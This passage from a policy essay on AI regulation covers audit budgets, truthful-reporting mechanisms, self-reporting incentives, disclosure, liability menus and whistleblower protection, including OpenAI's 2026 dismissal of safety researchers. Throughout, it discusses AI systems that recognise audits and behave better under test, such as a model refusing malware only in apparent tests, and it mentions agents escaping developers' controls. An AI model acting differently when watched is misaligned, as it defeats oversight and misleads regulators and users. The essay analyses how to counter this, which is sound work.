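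Clean claims would be easier to check if fewer developers made them. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study students who mark their own home exam and can cheat freely, while the teacher can call only some of them in for a supervised test. Their rule sets a cut-off. A student who claims a score at or below it gets the cut-off grade without a check. Above it, the chance of a check rises with the claim:

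chance of a check = (claimed score − cut-off) / (claimed score + largest penalty)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the cut-off is 0.5, and the harshest punishment for cheating is a zero, so the penalty term is 0. The teacher then checks 17% of claims of 0.6 and 50% of claims of 1. A student who deserves 0.3 and claims 1 gets 0.5 on average, the same as for an honest report. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on both accuracy and the number of checks if telling the truth must always be at least as good for a student as lying, and honest students must never lose by it.

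A regulator could treat safety claims in the same way. A developer that makes no claim about live behaviour would get permission only for low-risk uses and face few audits, while one that wanted to sell to hospitals would have to make the claim and expect an audit. If only 15 of the 100 deployments needed the claim, ten audits would be just enough to deter false claims, even at a detection rate of 20%. But Meir and colleagues warn that the problem becomes much harder when checks are noisy. Their exact rule assumes that a check always reveals the true score, which an audit may not do if the system recognises it.

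### When everybody files the clean report

The risk of lying also depends on how many other developers lie. Suppose, unlike in the standing example, that 60 of the 100 deployments are in breach and that systems never recognise audits. If all 60 developers admit it, the regulator can spread its ten audits over the 40 clean forms. A developer that then lied would face about a 24% chance of an audit and an expected fine of about 3.7 million euros, which is more than it would gain, so honesty is stable. If all 60 file clean forms, the chance falls to 10% and the expected fine to 1.5 million. Lying is then stable too, because no developer gains by switching to an admission.

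*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* assumes that the people who file reports settle on whichever stable outcome is worst for the auditor. One result is a minimum audit budget, which in the example is the number of deployments times the gain from lying, divided by the fine, or 100 × 2/15 = 13.3 audits a year. At or below that number, filing a clean form for every deployment remains a stable outcome under any audit policy, even one that adapts to the forms as they arrive. With 14 audits, the regulator could announce that if it received more clean forms than it expected, it would spend all its audits on them. The expected fine for lying would then be at least 2.1 million, more than the 2 million gain.

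Four more audits could therefore prevent all 60 false forms, if the regulator knows roughly how many clean forms to expect. In the running example, where 95 clean forms are honest, the same four audits would persuade the other five developers to report honestly. But if the detection rate is 20%, the regulator would need at least 67 audits.

A real filing contains many claims, such as those about safeguards, incidents and customers. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows how to set a separate audit rate for each, so the threshold for when a breach is worthwhile applies claim by claim. In one example from its model, a loan applicant can either fake a figure for assets or earn a real credential at three times the cost. The applicant fakes the figure when checks catch 5% of fakes but earns the credential when they catch 40%. Similarly, a developer that expects a check on a particular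 safeguard may decide that it is cheaper to build it than to claim it falsely.

In the same model, the best audit policy often leaves some faking, because deterring the people with least to lose would cost more than it is worth. So a regulator that finds a few false filings has not necessarily set its audit rates badly.

### What a false answer costs

Regulators can fine a developer for lying separately from the breach itself. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* studies offenders who understate what they can afford to pay. It finds that the best fine for the lie equals the fine for the offence divided by the chance of an audit, so that a liar expects to pay as much as someone who told the truth. In the running example, with 10% of deployments audited and a breach fine of 15 million euros, a developer caught lying would have to pay 150 million euros. If audits detected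 only 20% of lies, the fine would have to be 750 million.

The EU's AI Act does not follow this principle. Under Article 99, a company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling for breaching most duties on high-risk systems is 15 million or 3%. The maximum fine for misleading an authority is therefore lower than the maximum for the breach being concealed, although an authority might impose both. For general-purpose models, Article 101 sets the same ceiling for misleading the European Commission as for breaking the rules, 15 million or 3%. Only a company with a turnover of at least 25 billion could be fined 750 million under that article.

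These fines mostly concern answers to formal requests. A company that gives a misleading answer in an informal dialogue with the AI Office may not face the same fine. A regulator that wants to rely on an answer should therefore put the question in a formal request.

The wording of the question also matters, because a company that has never compared its system's behaviour in tests and in live use can truthfully reply that it knows of no difference. It would be better to ask what comparisons the company has run, on which versions, and with what results. Asking for facts and documents in this way is also safer legally. In competition cases, EU courts have held since the *Orkem* judgment of 1989 that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit a breach. The same limit probably applies to AI.

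### When a developer reports its own breach

A regulator can reward developers that report their own violations instead of threatening those that lie. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds this option to the standard theory of fines. In its model, the authority examines people with some probability and fines those it finds in breach. Someone who confesses pays a smaller fine and avoids the examination. A violator who cares only about money confesses if the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the probability of an examination.

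If the authority sets the reduced fine equal to what people who keep quiet pay on average, as many people break the law as before. But the authority saves the cost of finding and examining those who confess. People who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a large one.

In the running example, the expected fine for keeping quiet is 1.5 million euros if systems never recognise audits and 0.3 million at a detection rate of 20%. A developer that could confess and keep its gain would accept a reduced fine up to the expected fine. The regulator would then learn which five deployments were in breach without auditing any of them.

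In Kaplow and Shavell's model, however, the harmful act is over by the time anyone reports it, and the benefit is safe. An AI system in breach is usually still running, so a regulator that learns of the breach will order a repair. The developer then loses its gain as well as paying the reduced fine. It speaks only if

audit rate × detection rate × full fine ≥ reduced fine + gain lost through the repair

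| | Systems never recognise audits | Detection rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine for keeping quiet | €1.5 million | €0.3 million |
| Highest reduced fine the developer would accept if it kept its gain | €1.5 million | €0.3 million |
| The same if it had to repair and lost the whole gain | None: the regulator would have to pay it €0.5 million | None: the regulator would have to pay it €1.7 million |
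| Full fine at which it would report and repair for no penalty | €20 million | €100 million |

So the developer doesn't report in either case, even if the regulator offers to waive the fine completely. With a reduced fine of 1 million and a detection rate of 20%, the regulator would have to audit every deployment every year to get the developer to report.

If the reduced fine is zero, the condition is the same as the compliance threshold from the section on random and risk-based selection. So a regulator strong enough to make a developer report and repair a breach would already have deterred a developer that chose the breach for profit. Self-reporting mainly brings in other developers, such as those that discover a fault they never intended or have already earned most of what they will earn from a breach. A developer whose fault earns nothing and costs 0.2 million to repair would report it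 if the reduced fine were at most 0.1 million, even at a detection rate of 20%.

The reports a regulator receives will over-represent faults that are cheap to fix, while profitable breaches stay hidden. If the regulator sent its auditors wherever the most reports came from, it would mostly visit developers that had little to gain from keeping quiet. A developer might also report a small breach to draw attention away from a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell's rule exempts anyone who confesses from examination, but an AI regulator would do better to exempt only the reported breach.

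Lawmakers can also make reporting compulsory. Kaplow and Shavell note that American law punishes companies for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, in addition to any penalty for the release, and makes it a crime for drivers to leave the scene of an accident. New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. After AI agents escaped their developers' controls in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

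A penalty for not reporting works only if someone may discover the failure to report, so regulators need the power to investigate. In the running example, doubling the full fine to 30 million to punish concealment would raise the expected fine only from 0.3 to 0.6 million. Other sources of information could do more. If users, outside researchers or employees who contradict the company's report had a 12% chance a year of exposing the breach, the total chance of exposure, including audits, would be just above the 13.3% at which a developer would rather report and repair without penalty. The AI Act does not guarantee that a developer who reports will avoid a penalty. Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own breach when they set a fine, but it guarantees no particular discount.

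### What silence gives away

A regulator might not need to punish silence at all. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that a seller who stays silent about a product's quality gives itself away. Applied to AI developers, it has four premises:

1. Every developer has evidence of how its system behaves in tests and in live use.
2. The regulator knows that every developer has this evidence.
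3. Showing the evidence costs little, and a developer can withhold it but cannot forge it.
4. The regulator assumes that a silent developer is as bad as the average silent developer.

Suppose the failure rates of five developers' systems are 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percentage points higher in live use than in tests. If all five keep quiet, the regulator assumes the average, 15 points, for each of them. The developers at 0, 5 and 10 look better if they show their evidence, so they do. The average for the other two is 30, so the developer at 20 shows its evidence as well. Only the developer at 40 stays silent, so the regulator can infer its result and knows to audit it.

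The argument fails if the regulator cannot be sure that the developer has the evidence, because a silent developer may be hiding a bad result or may never have tested its system. Outsiders face a similar problem with New York employers that publish no audit of their hiring software.

The next table applies this to the running example. It assumes that some share of developers have compared tests with live use, that this share is the same for good and bad systems, and that every developer with a good result publishes it. The regulator spends all ten audits on deployments with no published result, and the detection rate is 20%.

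| Share of developers that have run the comparison | Silent deployments | Share of these in breach | Expected fine for a silent developer in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | €0.3 million |
| 40% | 62 | 8% | €0.5 million |
| 80% | 24 | 21% | €1.25 million |
| All | 5 | 100% | €5.4 million (two audits each) |

Silence helps a regulator choose audit targets only when nearly all developers have run the comparison. For the expected fine to reach the 2 million gained from a breach, at most 15 deployments can be silent, which requires about 90% of developers to have run it. If only 40% have, auditing the silent deployments works little better than choosing targets by lottery.

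A developer may also choose not to run the comparison. A bad result would force it to either make an expensive repair or knowingly hide the problem, and it may fear that its test report will one day be used as evidence against it. Without the test, it can stay silent like other developers and honestly say it doesn't know. Developers that already suspect a problem are the most tempted to skip the test. If they did, developers of bad systems would be less likely to have evidence than developers of good ones, and many of the silent companies would truly not know whether their systems are bad.

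A duty to test addresses this by making it a breach not to have the evidence. If every developer has to run the comparison and keep the result, the regulator knows that the evidence should exist. The regulator can discover a breach by asking for a document, which takes much less work than examining a system and is effective even if the system can detect an audit. The AI Act partly imposes such a duty for the general-purpose models with the greatest risks. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and to document that testing. It doesn't explicitly require a comparison between tests and live use.

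A developer that has a duty to test but prefers not to know about faults could use too few conversations to find a rare one, or a test that its model easily recognises. It could then show the regulator a genuine result that does not describe how the system treats customers. The third premise, that a developer cannot fake good evidence, is therefore not enough for a scrutiny-dependent system. The duty would also have to specify the sample size and require that half of the comparison come from records of live use.

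### Penalising a misdeclared mix of uses

A deployer may have to declare what customers use its system for, so that auditors can test it on a similar mix of tasks. This declaration is easier to check than a statement about hidden behaviour, but the deployer has a reason to exaggerate the share of easy tasks. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of scheduling requests and 9% of medical questions, and gets equal numbers of each, so its true failure rate is 5%. If the deployer declares that 80% of requests are about scheduling, an auditor who samples from the declared mix will find a failure rate of about 2.6%.

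deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a penalty based on a *scoring rule*, a formula that statisticians use to grade forecasts. The regulator, or a cloud platform or app store acting as a checkpoint, observes real requests after the audit. For each one, it adds up the squared gaps between the declared shares and what happened, counting 1 for the use that occurred and 0 for the others. On average this gives

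score = (squared distance between declared and true mix) + (a term that depends only on the true mix)

The score is lowest when the deployer declares the truth. The regulator multiplies the score by a penalty weight and charges the result. deVadoss proves that the hidden extra failure, meaning the true failure rate minus the declared one, can be at most

½ × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate) × √(number of uses × value of certification / penalty weight)

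Quadrupling the penalty weight therefore halves the limit. The limit never reaches zero, because the penalty grows with the square of the lie's size while the benefit of a small lie grows roughly in proportion to its size. Suppose the penalty weight is 20 million euros. Shifting 30 percentage points from medical questions to scheduling adds 3.6 million euros to the expected charge. Shifting one point adds only 4,000 euros, which is 900 times less, while the benefit is only about 30 times smaller. So at any finite penalty weight, the benefit of a small enough lie usually exceeds the added charge. deVadoss concludes that the regulator gets a limit on the damage from lying, "not a guarantee of honesty".

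The guaranteed limit can be loose. deVadoss simulated 500 cases, each with eight uses that had failure rates between 1% and 12%. The maximum permitted failure rate was 5%. With a penalty weight ten times the value of certification, the formula allows a hidden excess of up to 4.9 percentage points, but the simulated deployers hid far less than that. Without a penalty, deployments that were actually above the 5% limit passed in 45.7% of cases. With a weight of ten, they passed in 0.2%, about the same as when everyone told the truth, and 88% of deployers declared the exact mix.

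All this evidence comes from simulations, with no tests of language models or real companies. deVadoss designed the simulations after drafting the mathematical results, so they illustrate those results but don't test them independently. The simulated deployers also knew exactly how often their systems failed at each task and calculated the best lie, whereas real deployers would be less precise.

Honest deployers would also pay under this formula. In the example with two equal uses, a truthful declaration scores 0.5, so at a weight of 20 million an honest deployer would pay 10 million, while one whose system had a single use would pay nothing. The regulator could fix this by refunding the part of the charge that depends only on the observed mix. The refund would not depend on what the deployer declared, so it would not weaken the incentive to tell the truth.

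The regulator also has to see live requests to compare them with the declaration. The penalty does not address cases where the developer declares a system's uses correctly but the system behaves better whenever it detects a test. For this problem, deVadoss proposes sealed samples of live traffic.

### Letting developers choose their own regime

The regulator can also learn from what developers choose. Insurers do something similar when they offer a cheap policy with a large excess, which attracts careful drivers, alongside an expensive one with a small excess. The economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (The Wall Street Journal, March 2026), proposes giving AI developers a choice of two tracks. A developer can give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter compliance duties, or it can keep its secrets and accept *strict liability*, which means paying for the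 harm its system causes even if it was not careless. A safe developer should choose the audit because it has nothing to hide, and a risky one should prefer to keep its secrets and accept liability.

Whether developers sort themselves this way depends on the quality of the audit. Suppose the audit track guarantees one audit a year, with the standing example's fine of 15 million euros. If the auditor always finds a breach, a developer that expects to cause harm worth 10 million will choose liability, as Fryer intends. If the auditor finds a breach only 20% of the time, the developer expects a fine of only 3 million on the audit track, so it will choose that track and pretend to be safe. Developers that expect to cause the most harm gain the most from pretending. A very safe developer that wants to protect its trade secrets may choose liability, because it expects to cause almost no harm. With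 weak audits, the menu can therefore produce the reverse of the intended sorting.

Liability does not make a developer bear the full risk of a catastrophe its system might cause, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Liability also depends on victims knowing that an AI system harmed them, which a rejected job applicant may never learn.

*The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doesn't discuss Fryer's proposal but objects to special liability rules for decisions made with AI. It argues that the risk of lawsuits makes companies hesitate to use AI even where it would be fairer or more efficient than people. Fryer shares part of this worry. He writes that legal exposure has led companies he works with to give up hiring algorithms that chose on merit better than human judgement alone. His liability track would increase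 that exposure for some companies, although they could avoid this by accepting the audit.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, found a mathematical limit on a related kind of menu. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses from a set of licences, each with permitted earnings that depend on its test results. The regulator wants every non-compliant developer to expect a loss and stay out, and every compliant one to expect a profit. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if mixing non-compliant systems never produces a compliant one (strictly, the set of non-compliant test results must also include its boundary).

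Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 5% for men and 5% for women. Model A makes errors for 8% of men and no women, and model B for 8% of women and no men, so both break the rule. A developer that sends each customer to one of the two at random has an error rate of 4% for both groups and complies. Under any licence, this mixture's expected profit is the average of what A and B would earn, so if both would lose money, the mixture would too. The regulator must therefore either let in at least one of the two models that break the rule or keep out the mixture, which meets it.

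Regulators often write rules as checklists, and any checklist can have this problem because a system fails if it misses one item. Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, though this would exclude some developers that do comply. Their result also assumes that the tests show how the system behaves outside them, so the developer of a scrutiny-dependent system could still choose a licence meant for a better one.

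A menu also relies on developers knowing how risky their systems are. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers sincerely underestimate the harm their systems may do, and that regulators cannot observe what developers believe. Taxes based on harm then fail to produce the best outcome, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases its system too soon. Strict liability would probably fail for the same reason. An optimistic developer could also choose Fryer's audit track in good faith, and the regulator would learn only that the developer was confident.

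Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule that does not depend on what developers believe. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or must start with a trial among a limited group of users. It then uses the trial results to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. The researchers compare this to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, although Anthropic chose that restriction itself.

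In their model, the regulator and the developer both see the signal the trial produces. In practice, the developer would run the trial, hold the logs, and know that the regulator's decision depended on them. Trial users are real customers, so an AI model may find the trial harder to detect than a laboratory test, but the developer would know who those users were and could take unusual care with them until the trial ended.

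## What the developer's staff can tell a regulator

The engineers who run such a trial know whether its users get special care, and they do not share all of the company's reasons for keeping quiet. In the running example, a developer hides its breach because fixing it would mean losing the 2 million euros it gains from the breach. An engineer on a salary receives little of that money and may be troubled by the breach.

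Staff may stay silent because speaking out could harm them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. His refusal put nearly 2 million dollars of his equity at risk, until press coverage made the company back down. Staff on work visas who lose their jobs can also lose their right to stay in the country.

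Because each employee sees only part of the company, some reports will be mistaken. An engineer may report a stricter filter on auditors' accounts without knowing that the company's lawyers told the regulator about it months ago.

### How staff knowledge gets out

A *protected disclosure* is a report that an employer cannot legally retaliate against, for example by dismissing the person who made it. The law usually specifies who may report, what they may report and to whom. The regulator knows who made the report and can ask follow-up questions.

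*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests that staff could send a regulator anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Companies also run their own anonymous lines, such as the "integrity hotline" that OpenAI mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Reports to these lines help a regulator choose targets only if the regulator asks for the log of complaints, which it could do in any audit.

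Some regulators pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, gives them 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their tip, and its programme recovered more than 4 billion dollars between 2010 and 2023. With the running example's fine of 15 million euros, the reward would be 1.5 to 4.5 million. But the whistleblower is paid only if the audit exposes the breach, so at a detection rate of 20% the tip is worth 0.3 to 0.9 million on average. That would not make up for a loss as large as the one Kokotajlo risked. Regulators also cannot raise the reward above the fine, because a company and an employee could then stage a breach, pay the fine and split the difference.

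Interviewing staff during an audit can bring out information from people who would never volunteer it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews and whistleblower programmes among six ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement. Neither needs new technology, but according to the paper it is unclear how well either works. Interviews depend on how well people can lie, and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

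What a regulator learns from staff depends heavily on who picks the interviewees. If three people in a team of 40 know about a breach, an inspector who picks ten at random has a 59% chance of interviewing at least one of them. If the company picks the ten, it can leave all three out. An inspector could ask each person which deployment they would examine first and which records they would open. Staff can answer without accusing a colleague. If several people name the same system without having conferred, the regulator has a target for its audit.

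Outside evaluators talk to a model's engineers almost daily about accounts, missing logs and odd results. An engineer's remark that a log covers only one of the company's products may be more useful than a formal reply. Neither side thinks of this as whistleblowing, and the law mostly doesn't treat it that way. A regulator benefits only if the evaluators are allowed to pass on what they hear, which depends on the terms of their access.

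### What a tip is worth

Suppose staff send tips about 60% of the bad deployments and 5% of the good ones, the latter because of mistakes, grudges or partial knowledge. On average, 3 of the 5 bad deployments then attract a tip, and so do 4.75 of the 95 good ones. The chance that a deployment with a tip is bad is

3 / (3 + 4.75) ≈ 39%

Two bad deployments remain among the 92.25 without a tip, which is about 2.2%.

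Now suppose staff are afraid, and send tips about only 10% of the bad deployments and 2% of the good ones. That gives tips on 0.5 bad and 1.9 good deployments:

0.5 / (0.5 + 1.9) ≈ 21%

Staff send no tip about the other 97.6 of the 100 deployments, and 4.5 of those, or 4.6%, are bad. The share among all 100 is 5%. A tip quadruples the probability that a system is bad, but silence hardly lowers it. A regulator that took silence as reassurance would leave nine in ten of the bad systems unaudited.

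In the next table, the regulator audits every deployment with a tip and chooses the rest of its ten audits at random from the others. The detection rate is 20% throughout, and the number of tips shown is an average.

| | No tips | Staff are afraid | Staff speak freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments with a tip | 0 | 2.4 | 7.75 |
| Chance that a deployment with a tip is bad | – | 21% | 39% |
| Chance that one without a tip is bad | 5% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
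| Chance of exposing at least one breach in a year | 9.6% | 16% | 48% |
| Expected fine for a developer in breach | €0.3 million | €0.5 million | €1.8 million |

When staff speak freely, the expected fine comes close to the 2 million that a developer gains from a breach. A good tip may raise it further by identifying the configuration file or the week of logs that reveals the breach. The auditor can then check those records, so it matters less whether the system recognises the audit. If this raised the detection rate for deployments with a tip from 20% to 40%, the expected fine would be 3.6 million and the regulator would expose at least one breach in about three years out of four.

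Counting tips is a bad way to compare developers, because the count also depends on how freely staff speak. Suppose two developers each have 100 deployments. At the first, 5 are bad and staff speak freely, so the regulator receives tips about 7.75 deployments on average. At the second, 10 are bad but staff are afraid, so it receives tips about 2.8. The second developer has twice as many bad deployments but generates just over a third as many tips.

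### Thirty whistleblowers

The percentages in these examples are invented, and research on actual whistleblowers does not supply real ones. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, working mainly from interviews and news reports. Where they could not establish whether every case had a feature, they give a range whose lower end assumes that none of the unclear cases had it and whose upper end assumes that all of them did.

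**Rewards.** Money was among the motives in eight cases, while at least 26 of the 30 people seem to have acted partly on moral grounds. But only four of them used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the study is weak evidence of what rewards would do if they were widely available. Beri and Baker rely more on economic theory and on experiments showing that rewards make people more likely to report. They suggest that an AI programme might have to pay more than the SEC does, because staff may be giving up very lucrative careers.

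Of the 30 people, 57% to 67% suffered retaliation, 20% to 30% were unjustly dismissed, and four received death threats. At least 13 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report.

Only four of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number partly to their sources, which are less likely to cover anonymous whistleblowers because they rarely become famous, and partly to stress, which may have kept people from planning well. They still recommend an anonymous reporting channel.

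Half of the 30 whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. In the cases the researchers could date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. A regulator that waits for tips may therefore learn of a problem long after it appeared in the company's own complaints log.

The 30 cases are not a fair sample of whistleblowers, because both lists favour famous people whose reports succeeded. Even in a fair sample of that size, 17 known cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The cases are also of limited use for choosing audit targets, because Beri and Baker began with people who spoke and looked back at what had moved them. The tip calculation needs the share of bad systems that lead anyone to speak, which means starting with bad systems. People who kept quiet leave few traces,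 so nobody knows whether that share is closer to 60% or to 10% at AI companies.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

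The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. METR had contracted Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the agents' logs. He denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. A week after the phone inspections, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

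OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports the company's claim that the three broke its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved using Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

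Two of the three link their dismissal to outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang, the third, says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, she had needed that access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem. All three deny passing on confidential information.

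In a letter published on 8 October, the three researchers wrote that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, in a passage quoted by the blog thezvi. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

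The evidence for a chilling effect is what the three say they heard from former colleagues. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that some were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The effect could be real even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because the remaining staff cannot see what their colleagues did wrong and may avoid anything that might resemble it.

The public does not know what information the three fired researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether any of them were involved in the leak to The Information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI punished useful contact with evaluators or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. If a regulator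 hears less from OpenAI's staff in 2027, it will not be able to tell whether they have less to report.

### Worries that are not yet breaches of law

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were legal. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with the example of a company that releases a model against its own safety policy, which may be dangerous without breaking any law.

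AI systems that behave differently under scrutiny often don't plainly break any rule. For example, an engineer might find that a model refuses to write malware only when a request looks like a test. No rule in force plainly forbids that difference, although hiding it from a regulator may be illegal.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does it protect a worry that is not yet a breach of law? |
|---|---|---|
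| California's SB 53 | In force | Only about a danger of catastrophic size |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | In force | Only if a breach of EU law is very likely |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company has not responded appropriately |

Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for safety disclosures under California's SB 53 at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer with the malware flaw might reasonably believe that it could cause that much harm. A colleague who found that a hiring tool treats women worse except during bias tests could not reasonably believe this, and would have to rely on laws that protect reports of illegal discrimination. SB 53's whistleblower rules also cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical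 safety incidents, so they may not cover the engineers who configure the servers and know whether auditors get the same filters as customers.

The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Under the directive, people may report reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, so protection can begin before anyone breaks a rule, as long as the expected conduct would break one. The directive covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and those who work for a company's suppliers. The AI Office has also accepted anonymous tips online since November 2025.

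US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. LawAI considers the protection for warnings about danger the bill's most important feature, because it applies even when no law has been broken.

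In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) criticize the bill's wording on danger. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic. The reasonable-belief standard should soften this, since an employee would only have to show good reason to think the response was inadequate. But nobody knows how courts would read the bill's wording, which, according to Gitau and colleagues, has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

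Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill would usually not protect employees of independent evaluators against the developer, because the developer neither employs nor pays them. The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, although the main duties on frontier developers in the United States come from California, New York and Illinois. That gap would shrink if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make those state duties federal (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

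The bill would not protect even an employee of the developer for telling an evaluator something. It would protect disclosures only to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, and METR is none of these. The bill would have covered OpenAI's researchers if they had told a federal agency about a substantial danger that their company was neglecting, but not if they had told an outside evaluator the same thing.

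Congress had not passed the bill by 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), although Grassley had tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any bill not passed before a new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse. Neither the whistleblower bill nor SB 53 offers whistleblowers rewards.

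### Mistaken tips, trade secrets and publicity

Some tips will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. In the example where staff speak freely, 61% of the audits that follow a tip go to compliant deployments, compared with 95% of audits chosen by lottery. A whistleblower's motive is also a poor guide to whether the report is true. At least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seem to have held a grudge, though they come from lists of people whose reports succeeded.

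The greater danger is that a regulator punishes a company because of a false tip. Beri and Baker explain, following the economist Yehonatan Givati, that if false reports succeed often enough, companies expect a fine whether or not they comply, and so have less reason to comply. A regulator should therefore treat a tip as a reason to audit, never as a finding of a violation. It also needs enough staff to read the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and similar reports in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say the 30 to 50 staff who sift the tips are far too few.

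Companies object that staff who talk to outsiders may give away trade secrets. This is a serious concern in AI, where a model's design can be very valuable to a competitor. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', it told employees not to share model architectures with them. But a regulator that is only choosing which system to audit needs very little information. A tip such as "Compare the filter settings for the auditors' accounts with those for paying customers" contains no secret, and the auditor can then demand the settings under the regulator's own powers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can give governments commercially sensitive information at little risk if the government keeps it secure. Under the EU directive, a whistleblower who meets its conditions may lawfully disclose a trade secret.

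News coverage can also prompt tips. After a scandal, staff, former staff and rivals may all write in about the same company, and a regulator that acts on their tips would end up auditing whichever companies were recently in the news. Suppose headlines raise the share of bad deployments that draw a tip from 60% to 80%, and the share of good ones from 5% to 30%. The regulator now has 32.5 deployments with tips and ten audits, and the chance that a tipped deployment is bad falls from 39% to 12%.

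Regulators would be wrong to ignore late tips, though. They can ask whether a tip contains something that the press did not report and that an auditor can check, such as a file name, a date or an account setting. The Volkswagen employee who revealed the software spoke to officials more than a year after the road tests became public, but the information would have met both conditions.

### How a lottery protects the source

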